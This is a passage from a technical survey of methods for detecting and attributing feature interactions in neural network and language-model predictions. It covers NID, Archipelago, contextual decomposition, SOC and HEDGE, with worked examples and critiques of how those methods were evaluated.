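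Under these assumptions, suppose a user must decide from the scores alone which of two behaviours a model has near the input. By the theorem, the user's rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 1 in the worst case over all models with those behaviours, which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem limits what a user can learn from attribution methods that satisfy its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

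Bilodeau and colleagues build their counterexamples from sums of one-feature functions, which contain no interactions. For a one-feature function, completeness fixes the score as the output at the current value minus the average output over the baseline. By changing the function far from the input, they can produce any score without changing its behaviour nearby. Interaction scores would not help, because they would all be zero for these models. The theorem is a strong argument against using SHAP to decide which way to change a feature, but it gives no reason to prefer pair scores over single scores. It also doesn't cover what happens when a word is masked, because a word is either present or absent and does not vary continuously.

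A worst-case result could matter little in practice, so they also measured average performance. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. The changes covered 10% of the feature's range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular data. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. On images, every method was close to guessing.

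### Total error over all subsets

You, Qu and colleagues (2023) show in *Sum-of-Parts Models* that interactions can make an additive explanation fail. Their example is a model that multiplies $d$ features, each 0 or 1, at the input where all are 1. Deleting any set of one or more features lowers the output from 1 to 0. An additive explanation predicts this drop by summing the scores of the deleted features, so the scores would have to sum to 1 for every such set. This is impossible with two or more features, because each feature alone would need a score of 1, and any pair would then sum to 2.

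You et al. added up the errors over all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features and looked for the scores that minimize the total. They solved the problem by computer for 2 to 20 features and found that the minimum total grows roughly as $e^{0.665d}$. They proved a lower bound that can be computed for each $d$, but left exponential growth beyond 20 features as a conjecture.

For products, a short calculation settles it. Some best solution gives every feature the same score $a$, because the features are interchangeable and the total error is a convex function of the scores. The total is then

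$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} \binom{d}{k}\, |1 - ka|$$

For even $d$ this is smallest at $a = 2/d$, where it equals $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$. That is 184,755 for 20 features, and it grows exponentially. But the number of possible deletions grows slightly faster, so the average error per deletion slowly falls as features are added. For 20 features there are 1,048,576 possible deletions, and the average error is about 0.18. The Shapley values, which are 1/20 each, have larger errors. They imply that deleting half the features halves the output, when it actually drops to 0. Their average error is about 1/2 for any large number of features.

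Inserting features into an empty input gives very different results for the same model. The output is 0 until every feature is present, so scoring every feature zero predicts the output correctly for every coalition except the full one, with a total error of 1. But the full coalition is the prediction that needed explaining, and the zeros don't explain it.

To get exponential growth for insertions, You and colleagues use a sum of two overlapping products, one of the first two thirds of the features and one of the last two thirds. They again conjecture the growth from models with up to 20 features. The average error is small despite this growth. With 18 features, scores of zero have a total error of 128 over 262,144 coalitions. Still, no additive scores fit either model exactly.

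The problem comes from interactions in the function, not from the "highly correlated features" that You et al. blame, since their examples involve no data distribution. Scoring groups of features solves it. If a group's score counts only while all its members are present, a single score of 1 for the whole set of features correctly predicts the effect of every deletion and insertion in the product. The two overlapping products need two groups, and a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$. When masked features are set to zero, the sum of these group scores has the same form as the Möbius expansion.

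### When single-feature scores are enough

Additive scores are still useful despite these results. If features don't interact, so that each adds a fixed amount to any coalition, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and a reader can compute the output for any coalition by adding its features' scores to $v(\emptyset)$. Scores for single features are also easier to read. An input with 20 features has 20 single scores but 190 pairwise scores, more than most people will study to understand one decision.

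Even when features interact, an additive score can be a reasonable summary of how to divide credit among them. When a prediction needs both of two words, giving each word half the credit is as fair as any other split. But the score becomes misleading when a reader uses it to predict what the model would do without one of the words.

That use is safe when the value function is close to additive. A user can check this by masking random sets of features and comparing the outputs with the sums of the scores. The check should also include sets with only one or two features masked, since random sets would miss the only case that matters in the product example. Passing the check doesn't justify conclusions about small changes to a feature's value unless the model is also close to linear in that feature. Otherwise, the user must run the model on the changed values.

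If the check fails because of a few strong combinations, the user can merge the features involved. Treating "never fails" as one feature gives it a score of +2 and removes the misleading +1 for "fails". But the single-feature scores don't show which features to merge.

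## Finding interacting features in trained networks, 2018–2020

Merging "never" and "fails" into one feature fixes the explanation of that phrase, but this requires knowing beforehand that the two words interact. Interaction detection is the search for such groups of features. Interaction attribution is the separate task of measuring how much a given group contributed to a prediction.

Detecting an interaction and measuring its contribution to a prediction can give answers with opposite signs. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a review's score by 2 and together lower it by 3. The discrete derivative is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so the words interact. But a reader who asks how the pair affected the score expects the answer −3. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) use the same two words to argue that the discrete derivative is good for detecting an interaction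 but poor for reporting its contribution. Their research group had started with detection alone, initially by examining the weights of a trained network.

### Neural Interaction Detection

A feedforward neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in the last layer.

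Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) prove in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* that a group of features can interact only if some hidden unit receives all of them, directly or through earlier layers. If no hidden unit does, every unit in the last hidden layer lacks at least one feature in the group. We can group these units by a feature they lack and add up their contributions to the output, which gives a sum of functions that each ignore one feature in the group. By Friedman and Popescu's definition, an output that can be written this way has no interaction among the whole group.

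Most weights in a trained network are not exactly zero, so this rule by itself would allow every group to interact. The method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), therefore gives each group $S$ a strength at each unit $r$ of the first layer:

$$\omega_r(S) = z_r \,\min_{i \in S} |W_{ri}|$$

Here $W_{ri}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to the unit, and $z_r$ measures the unit's influence on the output. NID computes $z_r$ by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products. Because the slope of ReLU is never more than 1, $z_r$ is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit's value.

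The minimum correctly makes the strength zero when any member of the group has zero weight, unlike an ordinary average. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average in experiments, and the minimum recovered more true interactions than any of the others. To support the choice, they also used a quadratic function to approximate a single ReLU unit that receives two features. In this approximation, the coefficient of the product of the two features is the smaller weight times a factor between 0.6 and 0.75.

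A small network can reproduce the four outputs of the "never fails" example, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal to 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a masked word:

$$4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Only the first unit receives both words. Its influence is 4 and its smaller incoming weight is 1, so the pair's strength is 4. If the constant were −2 instead of −1, the unit would be zero for all four inputs and the interaction would vanish, but the strength would still be 4 because the formula does not use the constants. It also does not use signs, so replacing the 4 with −4 would reverse the interaction but leave the strength unchanged.

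Features can also share a unit without interacting. Tsang and colleagues give an example in which two units cancel exactly, which they consider highly unlikely in a trained network. But features can also share an always-active unit without interacting, even when nothing cancels. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + 2) - 2$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ whenever both features lie between −1 and 1, yet NID gives the pair a strength of 1. To reduce such errors, Tsang and colleagues train the network with a penalty on large weights. In one version they also add a small network for each feature, which can learn that feature's main effect and keep it out of the shared units.

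### Ranking the groups and choosing a cut-off

At each first-layer unit, NID sorts the features by absolute weight and selects the top two, the top three and so on as candidate groups. For a unit with weights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and an influence of 2, the group of the first two features has strength 1.6 and the group of all three has strength 0.2. NID then adds up each group's strength over all the units where it was selected and sorts the groups by their totals. With 30 features and 140 first-layer units, there are at most 4,060 candidates, compared with about a billion possible groups.

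A group of three features can score higher than the pairs within it, even though adding a feature can never raise the minimum. If three units weight the same three features in different orders, each may propose a different pair, but all three propose the same triple, so the triple's total can exceed each pair's.

The ranking does not show where the true interactions end. To find a cut-off, Tsang and colleagues fit an additive model with one small network for each feature and one for each of the top $K$ groups. They increase $K$ until this model predicts held-out data as well as the original network. On California housing prices, the top group was longitude and latitude. A median of two groups was enough to close 99% of the gap in error between a model without interactions and the full network. On a dataset of letter images, where the task was to tell A–M from N–Z, the method returned a single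 group of all 16 features, which is plausible for such an arbitrary task but explains little.

### Ten test functions

Nobody knows the true interactions in real data, so Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten artificial functions of ten features. They trained networks on data generated from each function and checked which pairs NID ranked highest. The first function, in use since Hooker's 2004 work, adds and subtracts five terms. The simplest are the arcsine of $x_4$, the product of $x_2$ and $x_7$, and the logarithm of the sum of $x_3$ and $x_5$. One of the larger terms raises $\pi$ to the power $x_1x_2$ and multiplies the result by the square root of twice $x_3$. The other multiplies the ratio of $x_9$ to $x_{10}$ by the square root of the ratio of $x_7$ to $x_8$.

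In lecture slides, Liu (2018) lists the interactions among ten features as {1, 2, 3}, {3, 5}, {7, 8, 9, 10} and {2, 7}. These groups contain 11 of the 45 possible pairs. Feature 4 has only a main effect, and feature 6 has no effect.

The score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The comparison included two-way ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso, a penalised regression, both of which look for products of features. It also included the H statistic and Additive Groves, the method that compares restricted and unrestricted models.

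| Method | Function 1 | Function 5 | Function 6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.992 | 0.544 | 0.780 | 0.721 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| H statistic | 0.754 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| NID, plain network | 0.970 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| NID, separate main effects | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

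NID clearly beats the older statistical methods on average. Its lead over Additive Groves is less secure, because most of it comes from the fifth function. Without that function, the version of NID with separate main effects averages 0.91 and Additive Groves 0.90. NID scores only 0.70 on the sixth function because that function contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$. Three separate one-feature curves can approximate this term well, so the network learned main effects instead of the interaction.

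NID's larger advantage is speed, as it ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves and found a similar share of the higher-order interactions. In another test, with 1,000 features and 950 interacting pairs, it reached an AUC of 0.984.

### What the weights leave out

Tsang and colleagues report that NID often merges several linked pairwise interactions into one larger group. For example, it may return all three features together for the function $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, which contains only pairwise interactions. NID can also miss interactions or report false ones when features are correlated. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) followed it with *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, which directly penalises the order of interactions during training, so that the network becomes a sum of functions of small groups of features. Because NIT requires control over the training, it can't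 explain a network that already exists.

NID uses only a network's weights, so it describes the whole network and can't identify interactions specific to one input. In a sentiment network, "not" may interact with "bad" in one sentence and have no effect in another, but the weights are the same for both. The method also needs each feature to have its own weights into the first layer, as columns in a table do. A convolutional image network applies the same small set of weights at every position, so its weights can't show which part of a particular picture matters. Most language models use attention, which computes the strength of the connections between words separately for each text.

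In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) also used the network's weights to detect interactions but measured interaction strength differently. Their method divides all absolute weights by the largest and removes every connection. It then lowers a threshold from 1, restoring connections from strongest to weakest. A group of features is *born* when connections link exactly those features to the output, and it *dies* when another feature joins them. The group's persistence is the difference between the two thresholds, so a group born at 0.8 that dies at 0.3 has a persistence of 0.5. The method computes the group's persistence for every first-layer unit and sums the squares to measure its strength.

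The measure comes from topology, where it separates lasting features of a shape from noise. Liu and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can change a group's strength only by a limited amount, but the limit is loose. In their test network, which had 64 units in the first layer, the limit allows a change of 0.77 in strength when each rescaled weight changes by at most 0.001, while the change they measured was 0.09.

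Liu and colleagues used the same ten functions and applied both methods to the same networks. The topological method averaged 0.957 and NID 0.951. NID had averaged only 0.92 in its original paper, before the retraining, so how the network was trained mattered more than which of the two methods was used. They also adapted the topological method to single inputs by multiplying each weight by the value of the unit it comes from, but they call their image experiments exploratory.

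### Mahé: a small network around one input

*Can I Trust You More?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced Mahé, which applies NID to any model. Mahé makes thousands of altered copies of an input, as LIME does, and records the model's output for each. It trains a small feedforward network on these results and runs NID on that network. It then fits a linear model, freezes it, and adds a small network for each group of features NID detects, to explain what the linear model missed. Because Mahé alters the features independently, correlations in the original data no longer interfere with NID.

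For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", the linear model explained 62% of the variance in the sentiment network's outputs. Adding an interaction between "not" and "bad" raised this to 75%, and adding another among "not", "bad" and "bland" raised it to 92%. Averaged over sentences with detected interactions, adding the full set of interactions cut the squared error from 0.101 to 0.024. These errors come from altered copies of the sentences that Mahé had not used for fitting, so overfitting alone does not explain the improvement.

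Mahé can also check whether an interaction has the same effect everywhere. In an English-to-French translation model, pairs such as "this" and "event" always pushed the translation towards "cet", the form of "this" that French uses before a masculine noun starting with a vowel. Tsang and colleagues retrained the model to reverse the effect of such a pair around a single sentence. The effect also reversed in at least 93% of the other sentences where they detected it. This is better evidence than a good fit, because it shows that the detected interaction corresponds to something the model uses in many sentences. The retraining lowered translation quality by an average of 2.7%.

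Sixty online workers compared LIME's word scores with scores that included one interaction, with five judgments for each of 40 sentences. The majority preferred the version with the interaction for 65% of the sentences (reported p = 0.029). If 65% means 26 of 40 sentences, the reported p-value matches an approximate one-sided test, while an exact test gives 0.04 one-sided and 0.08 two-sided. The evidence for a preference is therefore weak, and the study did not test whether the workers understood the model better.

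Mahé has to train several networks for every input it explains. Its results also depend on how much the altered copies of the input are allowed to differ from the original. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that NID's mistakes carry over to Mahé.

### Archipelago

The 2020 method that separates detection from attribution, Archipelago, uses only the model's outputs. Its detector, ArchDetect, computes the discrete derivative of each pair in two coalitions, with all the other features masked and with all of them present. It squares the results and averages them:

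$$\bar\omega_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\Delta_{ij}v(\emptyset)^2 + \Delta_{ij}v(N \setminus \{i,j\})^2\Bigr]$$

This form applies to words and image regions. For numerical features, ArchDetect also divides each derivative by both features' distances from their baseline values. For "never" and "fails" in "never fails to disappoint", the two derivatives are +4 and −7, so the strength is (16 + 49)/2 = 32.5. Squaring keeps the two derivatives from cancelling, which they partly do in the Shapley interaction index.

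Many feature pairs share the same model evaluations, so ArchDetect needs at most $n^2 + n + 2$ evaluations for $n$ features. That is 1,642 for 40 features and about a million for a 1,000-word document.

The user then chooses how many of the top pairs to keep, and Archipelago merges pairs that share a feature. If the kept pairs are "never" with "fails" and "fails" with "disappoint", they become one group of three words. Merging finds large groups without testing them, but it also joins features that each interact with a third feature and not with each other.

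ArchAttribute then scores each group by the output when only that group is present, minus the output when everything is masked:

$$\phi(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset)$$

For "bad" and "awful" this gives the expected −3. The score includes each word's own effect as well as their interaction. The scores add up to the prediction if no features interact across groups, but otherwise they may not. For example, if a user keeps only the pair "never fails" in the three-word phrase, the pair scores +2 and "disappoint" scores −2, for a total of 0, but the phrase's output is −3.

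Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four artificial functions of 40 features. It scored an AUC of 1.0 on all four, while the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on three of them. But those three functions suit the two coalitions that ArchDetect tests. One contains rules that apply only when 20 particular features all have their original values. As with the earlier rule of twenty conditions, a random coalition almost never contains the 18 features other than the pair being tested, so methods that sample coalitions this way rarely detect the interaction. ArchDetect detects it because it always tests the full input.

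ArchDetect can also miss interactions. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 when an email contains at least three of six suspicious words, and it is given an email with all six. With the other four words masked, adding any two words leaves the output at 0. With the other four present, removing any two leaves it at 1. ArchDetect therefore gives all 15 pairs a strength of zero, and ArchAttribute gives each word a score of zero for a prediction of 1. Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that large interactions do not depend on a mixture of present and masked features. To support this assumption, they added random mixtures to the average and found that the list of top pairs soon stabilised for a text model and an image model. However, they compared each list only with the one before it, and each new mixture has less weight in the average, so the lists would become more alike in any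 case.

"How Does This Interaction Affect Me?" (2020) compared Archipelago's scores with existing human labels for phrases in film reviews and objects in photographs, but did not include a user study. For the top and bottom tenths of scores, the correlation with the phrase labels was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, Archipelago's attribution method, 0.794 for the next best method, which works only on text, and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. The test favours ArchAttribute because a phrase's label describes the phrase by itself, and ArchAttribute runs the model on the phrase by itself. An interaction index measures what the combination adds to its parts, so its low correlation doesn't show that it is wrong. Agreement with human labels also doesn't show that a score describes the model correctly, since a model can misclassify a phrase that people understand.

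*H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting groups of features in image classifiers, still uses Archipelago as a comparison method. It runs the original code and fixes the number of groups at five for both methods.

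## Scoring phrases in text classifiers, 2018–2024

Text classifiers gave researchers an early test for group scores, because one word can reverse the effect of the words around it. "Favorite" is strongly favourable, but "used to be my favorite" is a complaint, and a "but" in the middle of a review can overturn everything before it. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews, divides each sentence into nested phrases according to its grammar and provides a human sentiment label for every phrase. Researchers could therefore check whether a method's score for a phrase matched the human label.

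### Splitting the state of an LSTM

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, worked with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), then a basic building block of language software. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal vector, the cell state, after each word:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with entries between 0 and 1. The gate $f_t$ sets how much old content the network keeps, and $i_t$ sets how much new content it adds. The gates and the new content all depend on the current and earlier words, so words interact through these products.

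Contextual decomposition (CD) scores a phrase by writing every state of the network as a sum $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves other words. Suppose the phrase contributes 0.6 to a gate and the rest of the sentence contributes 0.2, while the phrase contributes 1 to the new content and the rest contributes −2. The product is 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. CD multiplies out the brackets, assigns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to $\beta$, and puts the other three terms, which total −1.4, into $\gamma$. After the last word, the output weights convert the final $\beta$ into the phrase's score.

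The gates and the content also pass through curved functions such as tanh, which don't split into sums. CD divides their output with the Shapley value. With two parts, the phrase gets

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(\beta) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(\beta+\gamma) - \tanh(\gamma)\bigr]$$

The second bracket contains $\gamma$, so a phrase's score still depends on the rest of the sentence. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on CD, makes a related point, calling the decomposition an approximation because the words combine nonlinearly and because dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions adds further error.

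Murdoch and colleagues measure a negation by subtracting the scores of the negating word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole expression. On SST, these differences clearly separated phrases like "isn't a bad film" from phrases like "isn't very interesting". Leaving out one part at a time gave scores that overlapped around zero for the two groups.

Another test used reviews in which a phrase covering between a third and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a method separates positive from negative phrases, CD scored 0.74 and the next best method, the plain gradient, scored 0.61. CD had a smaller lead for single words on SST, where its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a simple word-by-word classifier, compared with 0.72 for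 Integrated Gradients. On Yelp reviews, an older method had a higher correlation than CD, 0.56 to 0.52.

### Building a tree from the words up

CD scores any phrase a user chooses, but a sentence of 20 words has 210 contiguous phrases. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, proposed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to pick out a few of them. They first extended CD to other networks, including image models. At a ReLU unit, for example, the phrase's part, $\beta$, becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$, and the remainder of the unit's output is assigned to the rest of the input.

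ACD then builds a tree, starting with the highest-scoring words. It extends each selected group by one neighbouring word, ranks the extended groups by how much the extra word changes the CD score, and repeats this until it has selected every word. In one review that the LSTM misclassified, the tree gave the correct sentiment to "a great ensemble cast" and to a long negative phrase about an ordinary film. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined.

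The ranking does not isolate interactions, however, because the change in score when a word joins a group includes that word's own effect. Even in a model that only adds up word scores, and so has no interactions, ACD would prioritise a neighbouring word with a high score, and the resulting phrase would look like an interaction.

### Taking the context out of a phrase's score

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, argued that a phrase must be scored independently of the surrounding words before the effect of combining it with another phrase can be measured. CD and ACD don't do this, because the surrounding words affect their scores. Plain occlusion, which masks the phrase and records the change in the model's output, has the same problem. If a model outputs −2 for "not good" and −1 for "not", occlusion gives "good" a score of −1.

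Their solution, sampling and occlusion (SOC), replaces the $N$ words around the phrase with words drawn from a language model. For each replacement it runs the classifier with the phrase present and with the phrase masked, and it averages the differences over $K$ samples:

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(\hat{x}_k) - s(\hat{x}_k \setminus p)\bigr]$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the sentence with its $k$-th set of new neighbours, and $s$ is the classifier's output. Most neighbours of "good" are not negations, so the average for "good" should be positive. Jin and colleagues used $N = 10$ and $K = 20$. They also applied the sampling inside CD and called the result SCD.

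The phrase scores were compared with human labels of SST phrases for two classifiers, an LSTM and BERT. BERT is a larger network that uses attention to relate all the words of a text to one another. Neither classifier had been trained on these labels.

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels, BERT | Correlation with phrase labels, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 |
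| GradSHAP (word scores only) | 0.599 | 0.540 |
| Phrase fed to the model alone | 0.489 | 0.559 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 |
| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 |

SOC has a clear lead on BERT, but GradSHAP, an additive method that combines Integrated Gradients with SHAP, comes within 0.003 of SCD on that model. Word scores alone therefore account for much of the agreement with phrase labels. The test also favours SOC, just as Archipelago's test favoured ArchAttribute, because the labels and SOC's scores both describe phrases outside their sentences.

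On the LSTM, scoring a phrase by feeding it to the model alone did almost as well as SOC. Jin and colleagues showed the weakness of this method by training another LSTM on the same reviews plus isolated words with reversed labels. The new LSTM classified reviews as accurately as the first, but the method's correlation with phrase labels fell to 0.09, while the correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.55. ArchAttribute also runs the model on a group of features alone, so its scores may have the same weakness.

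Because a SOC score averages over contexts, it describes how the model usually responds to a phrase, which may differ from its response in the sentence under study. Jin and colleagues accept that this moves their method towards global explanation.

### Splitting a sentence at its weakest point

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it into smaller spans until only single words remain. At each step, it considers every place where it could split a span in two and chooses the one where the two sides interact least. It measures this interaction with the Shapley interaction index, treating the other current spans as the remaining players but considering only the nearest ones to save computation. To score a span, HEDGE masks everything else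 and subtracts the model's highest output for any other class from its output for the predicted class.

HEDGE's main test deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. With BERT on SST, the average fall was 0.479 for HEDGE and 0.464 for leaving out one word at a time. On longer film reviews from IMDB, it was 0.411 for HEDGE and 0.355 for the best competitor. Chen and colleagues took the word scores from the bottom level of the tree, so this test didn't evaluate the rest of it. In a separate test of phrases, they scattered the words of the top-scoring phrase across the sentence. That lowered BERT's confidence by 0.124 on SST but the LSTM's by only 0.020, which suggests BERT relied more on words staying together.

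### One sentence, three trees

A model of "not very good" with invented outputs, where positive numbers are favourable, shows how much the procedure matters.

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −2 |
| very, good | 3 |
| all three | −1 |

A simplified version of ACD's bottom-up merging, using these outputs as the scores, starts from "good", which scores 2. Its only neighbour is "very", and adding it raises the score to 3, so the first phrase is "very good". Adding "not" last lowers the score to −1.

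HEDGE measures the output for the predicted class. That class is negative here, so every sign flips. HEDGE uses probabilities, but this example uses raw outputs to keep the arithmetic simple. Cutting after "not" gives two parts with an interaction of 1 − 1 + 3 + 0 = 3, and cutting after "very" gives two parts with an interaction of 1 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 2. The second interaction is smaller, so HEDGE divides the sentence into "not very" and "good".

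The sign matters because HEDGE picks the lowest value, not the one closest to zero. If it measured positive sentiment instead, the two interactions would be −3 and −2, and it would cut after "not". For the same reason, two redundant words that both support the prediction get a lower interaction score than two unrelated words, so HEDGE tends to separate the redundant words early.

Neither tree contains the sentence's strongest interaction, between "not" and "good", because the "very" between them keeps them from forming a group. Their discrete derivative is −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3, compared with +1 for "very" and "good" and 0 for "not" and "very". In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested other interaction methods on artificial languages. They left out the descendants of CD and noted that these allow only contiguous groups to interact.

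Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, dropped this restriction. Their method merges whichever two groups interact most, wherever they are in the text, so in the example it joins "not" and "good" first. They argue that the restriction doesn't suit attention, which relates all words at once, or tasks that compare two sentences. In one example, BERT predicts whether a sentence about an available buffet implies that a place "has a" buffet. The words that matter, "has a" and "available", are in different sentences.

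They measured how far BERT's confidence fell when they removed the top 10% or 20% of words, averaged over SST and a sentence-comparison dataset. Confidence fell 62.8 points with their method, 56.2 with LIME, 54.7 with HEDGE and 47.9 with ACD. A version restricted to neighbouring groups did worse than the full method at every cut-off.

A control that merged groups at random slightly beat ordinary word scores at some cut-offs on SST, though not on the other dataset. Some of the gain on short sentences may therefore come from having more groups to choose from. Baseline results also differ between studies. Deleting LIME's top 20% of words lowered BERT's confidence on SST by 49.7 points in this study but by 13.4 in the HEDGE study.

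Even when distant words can join, a tree can't represent every interaction, because it puts each word in only one group at each level. In the example, "good" interacts with both "very" and "not", but no tree can have both pairs as groups.

The clustering rule can also change the result when the scoring rule stays the same. Chen and colleagues used HEDGE's interaction score both to split "a waste of good performance" into smaller phrases and to merge its words into larger ones. Splitting produced the phrase "waste of good" midway, while merging joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. They attribute the difference to errors in the approximate interaction scores, which are larger at the bottom of the hierarchy, where there are more spans, and accumulate during merging.

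Some trees come partly from grammar, so they can look sensible to a linguist without showing how the classifier combines words. For their SST examples, Jin and colleagues placed SOC scores on the treebank's parse tree. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, group distant words in half the time SOC takes to build its trees, but they train part of their grouping rule to reproduce grammatical structure.

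Singh and colleagues cited the stability of ACD's trees as evidence that they capture something real. They altered images of handwritten digits just enough to change a network's prediction. The order in which pixels entered the tree after the alteration correlated with the original order at 0.59 to 0.76, compared with 0.13 to 0.26 for trees built from occlusion scores. Stability is desirable in an explanation, but the alterations changed the prediction, so a faithful explanation should have changed too.

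### Did the trees help people?

Singh and colleagues asked eleven graduate students, who had all taken a machine-learning class, to pick the more accurate of two models from explanations of the models' predictions. The weaker model was a copy of the stronger one with some weights shuffled, which cut accuracy on SST from 85.8% to 79.8%. Each student judged three sets of examples for every combination of method and dataset, and the sets were the same for all four methods.

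On SST, only ACD and CD led to better choices than guessing. ACD's advantage over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its advantage over CD was not, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the decomposition than for the tree. On ImageNet photographs, only ACD beat guessing, and its comparisons with the other methods gave p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

The students also ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the model. ACD ranked significantly higher than the others on SST and ImageNet, averaging 3.5 out of 4 on ImageNet. All the examples were correct predictions by the better model, so the ranking can't show whether the explanations would also make students trust wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues repeated the ranking with BERT on SST, and SOC significantly beat both ACD and GradSHAP.

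In a more demanding task, Chen, Zheng and Ji showed nine online workers a total of 100 IMDB reviews with the top-scoring words or phrase from each method, at most five words long, but no trees. The workers guessed the model's prediction from each explanation. With the LSTM, their guesses matched the model's prediction 89% of the time for HEDGE, 85% for LIME, 82% for leaving out one word, and 68% for ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME was about four reviews.

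Outside text classification, *HiBRIDGE* (2026) compared hierarchical with flat explanations of a robot's behaviour in group conversations. Shown both side by side, participants chose the hierarchical version significantly more often, but their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Neither version helped them predict what the robot would do next. There is thus better evidence that people like hierarchical explanations than that they learn more from them. None of the text studies tested whether a reader could use a tree to predict the model's output on a changed sentence.

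### Longer texts and models that write

These methods suit classifiers that read a sentence or a short review. CD needs a separate rule for each type of layer, and the versions that Jin and colleagues adapted to BERT did poorly. SOC works on any classifier, but with 20 samples it runs the model 40 times per phrase. Scoring all 1,999 groups in a tree over a 1,000-word document therefore takes about 80,000 runs, even when the tree is given. HEDGE explains a predicted class, which a model that writes text does not have.

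For large language models, researchers have turned to methods that search for a small number of strong interactions using only the model's outputs on masked inputs. One of these methods, SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, can link words or sentences anywhere in the input. It does not need a tree, so one word can belong to several interactions.

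## Dividing a prediction among groups of features, 2019–2023

ArchAttribute, SOC and HEDGE each score a group of features by a different rule, and nothing in the rules shows which one is right. Shapley avoided this problem for single features by listing axioms that only one rule satisfies. Researchers later extended those axioms to groups and found that many rules satisfy them.

### Why four axioms are not enough

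An explanation of maximum order $k$ gives a score to every group of up to $k$ features. Tsai and colleagues keep linearity unchanged and extend Shapley's other three axioms as follows:

- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score, both alone and when combined with the same other features.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and so does every group that contains it.
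- Efficiency: the scores of all groups up to order $k$ add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

When the maximum order is two, these axioms do not determine a unique explanation of the three-way AND, which outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The function's only nonzero Möbius coefficient is a 1 for the whole group. The explanation has no score for that group, so it must divide the 1 among the single features and the pairs. By symmetry, every feature gets the same score $a$ and every pair the same score $b$. Efficiency then requires $3a + 3b = 1$, which holds for any $a$ if $b = 1/3 - a$.

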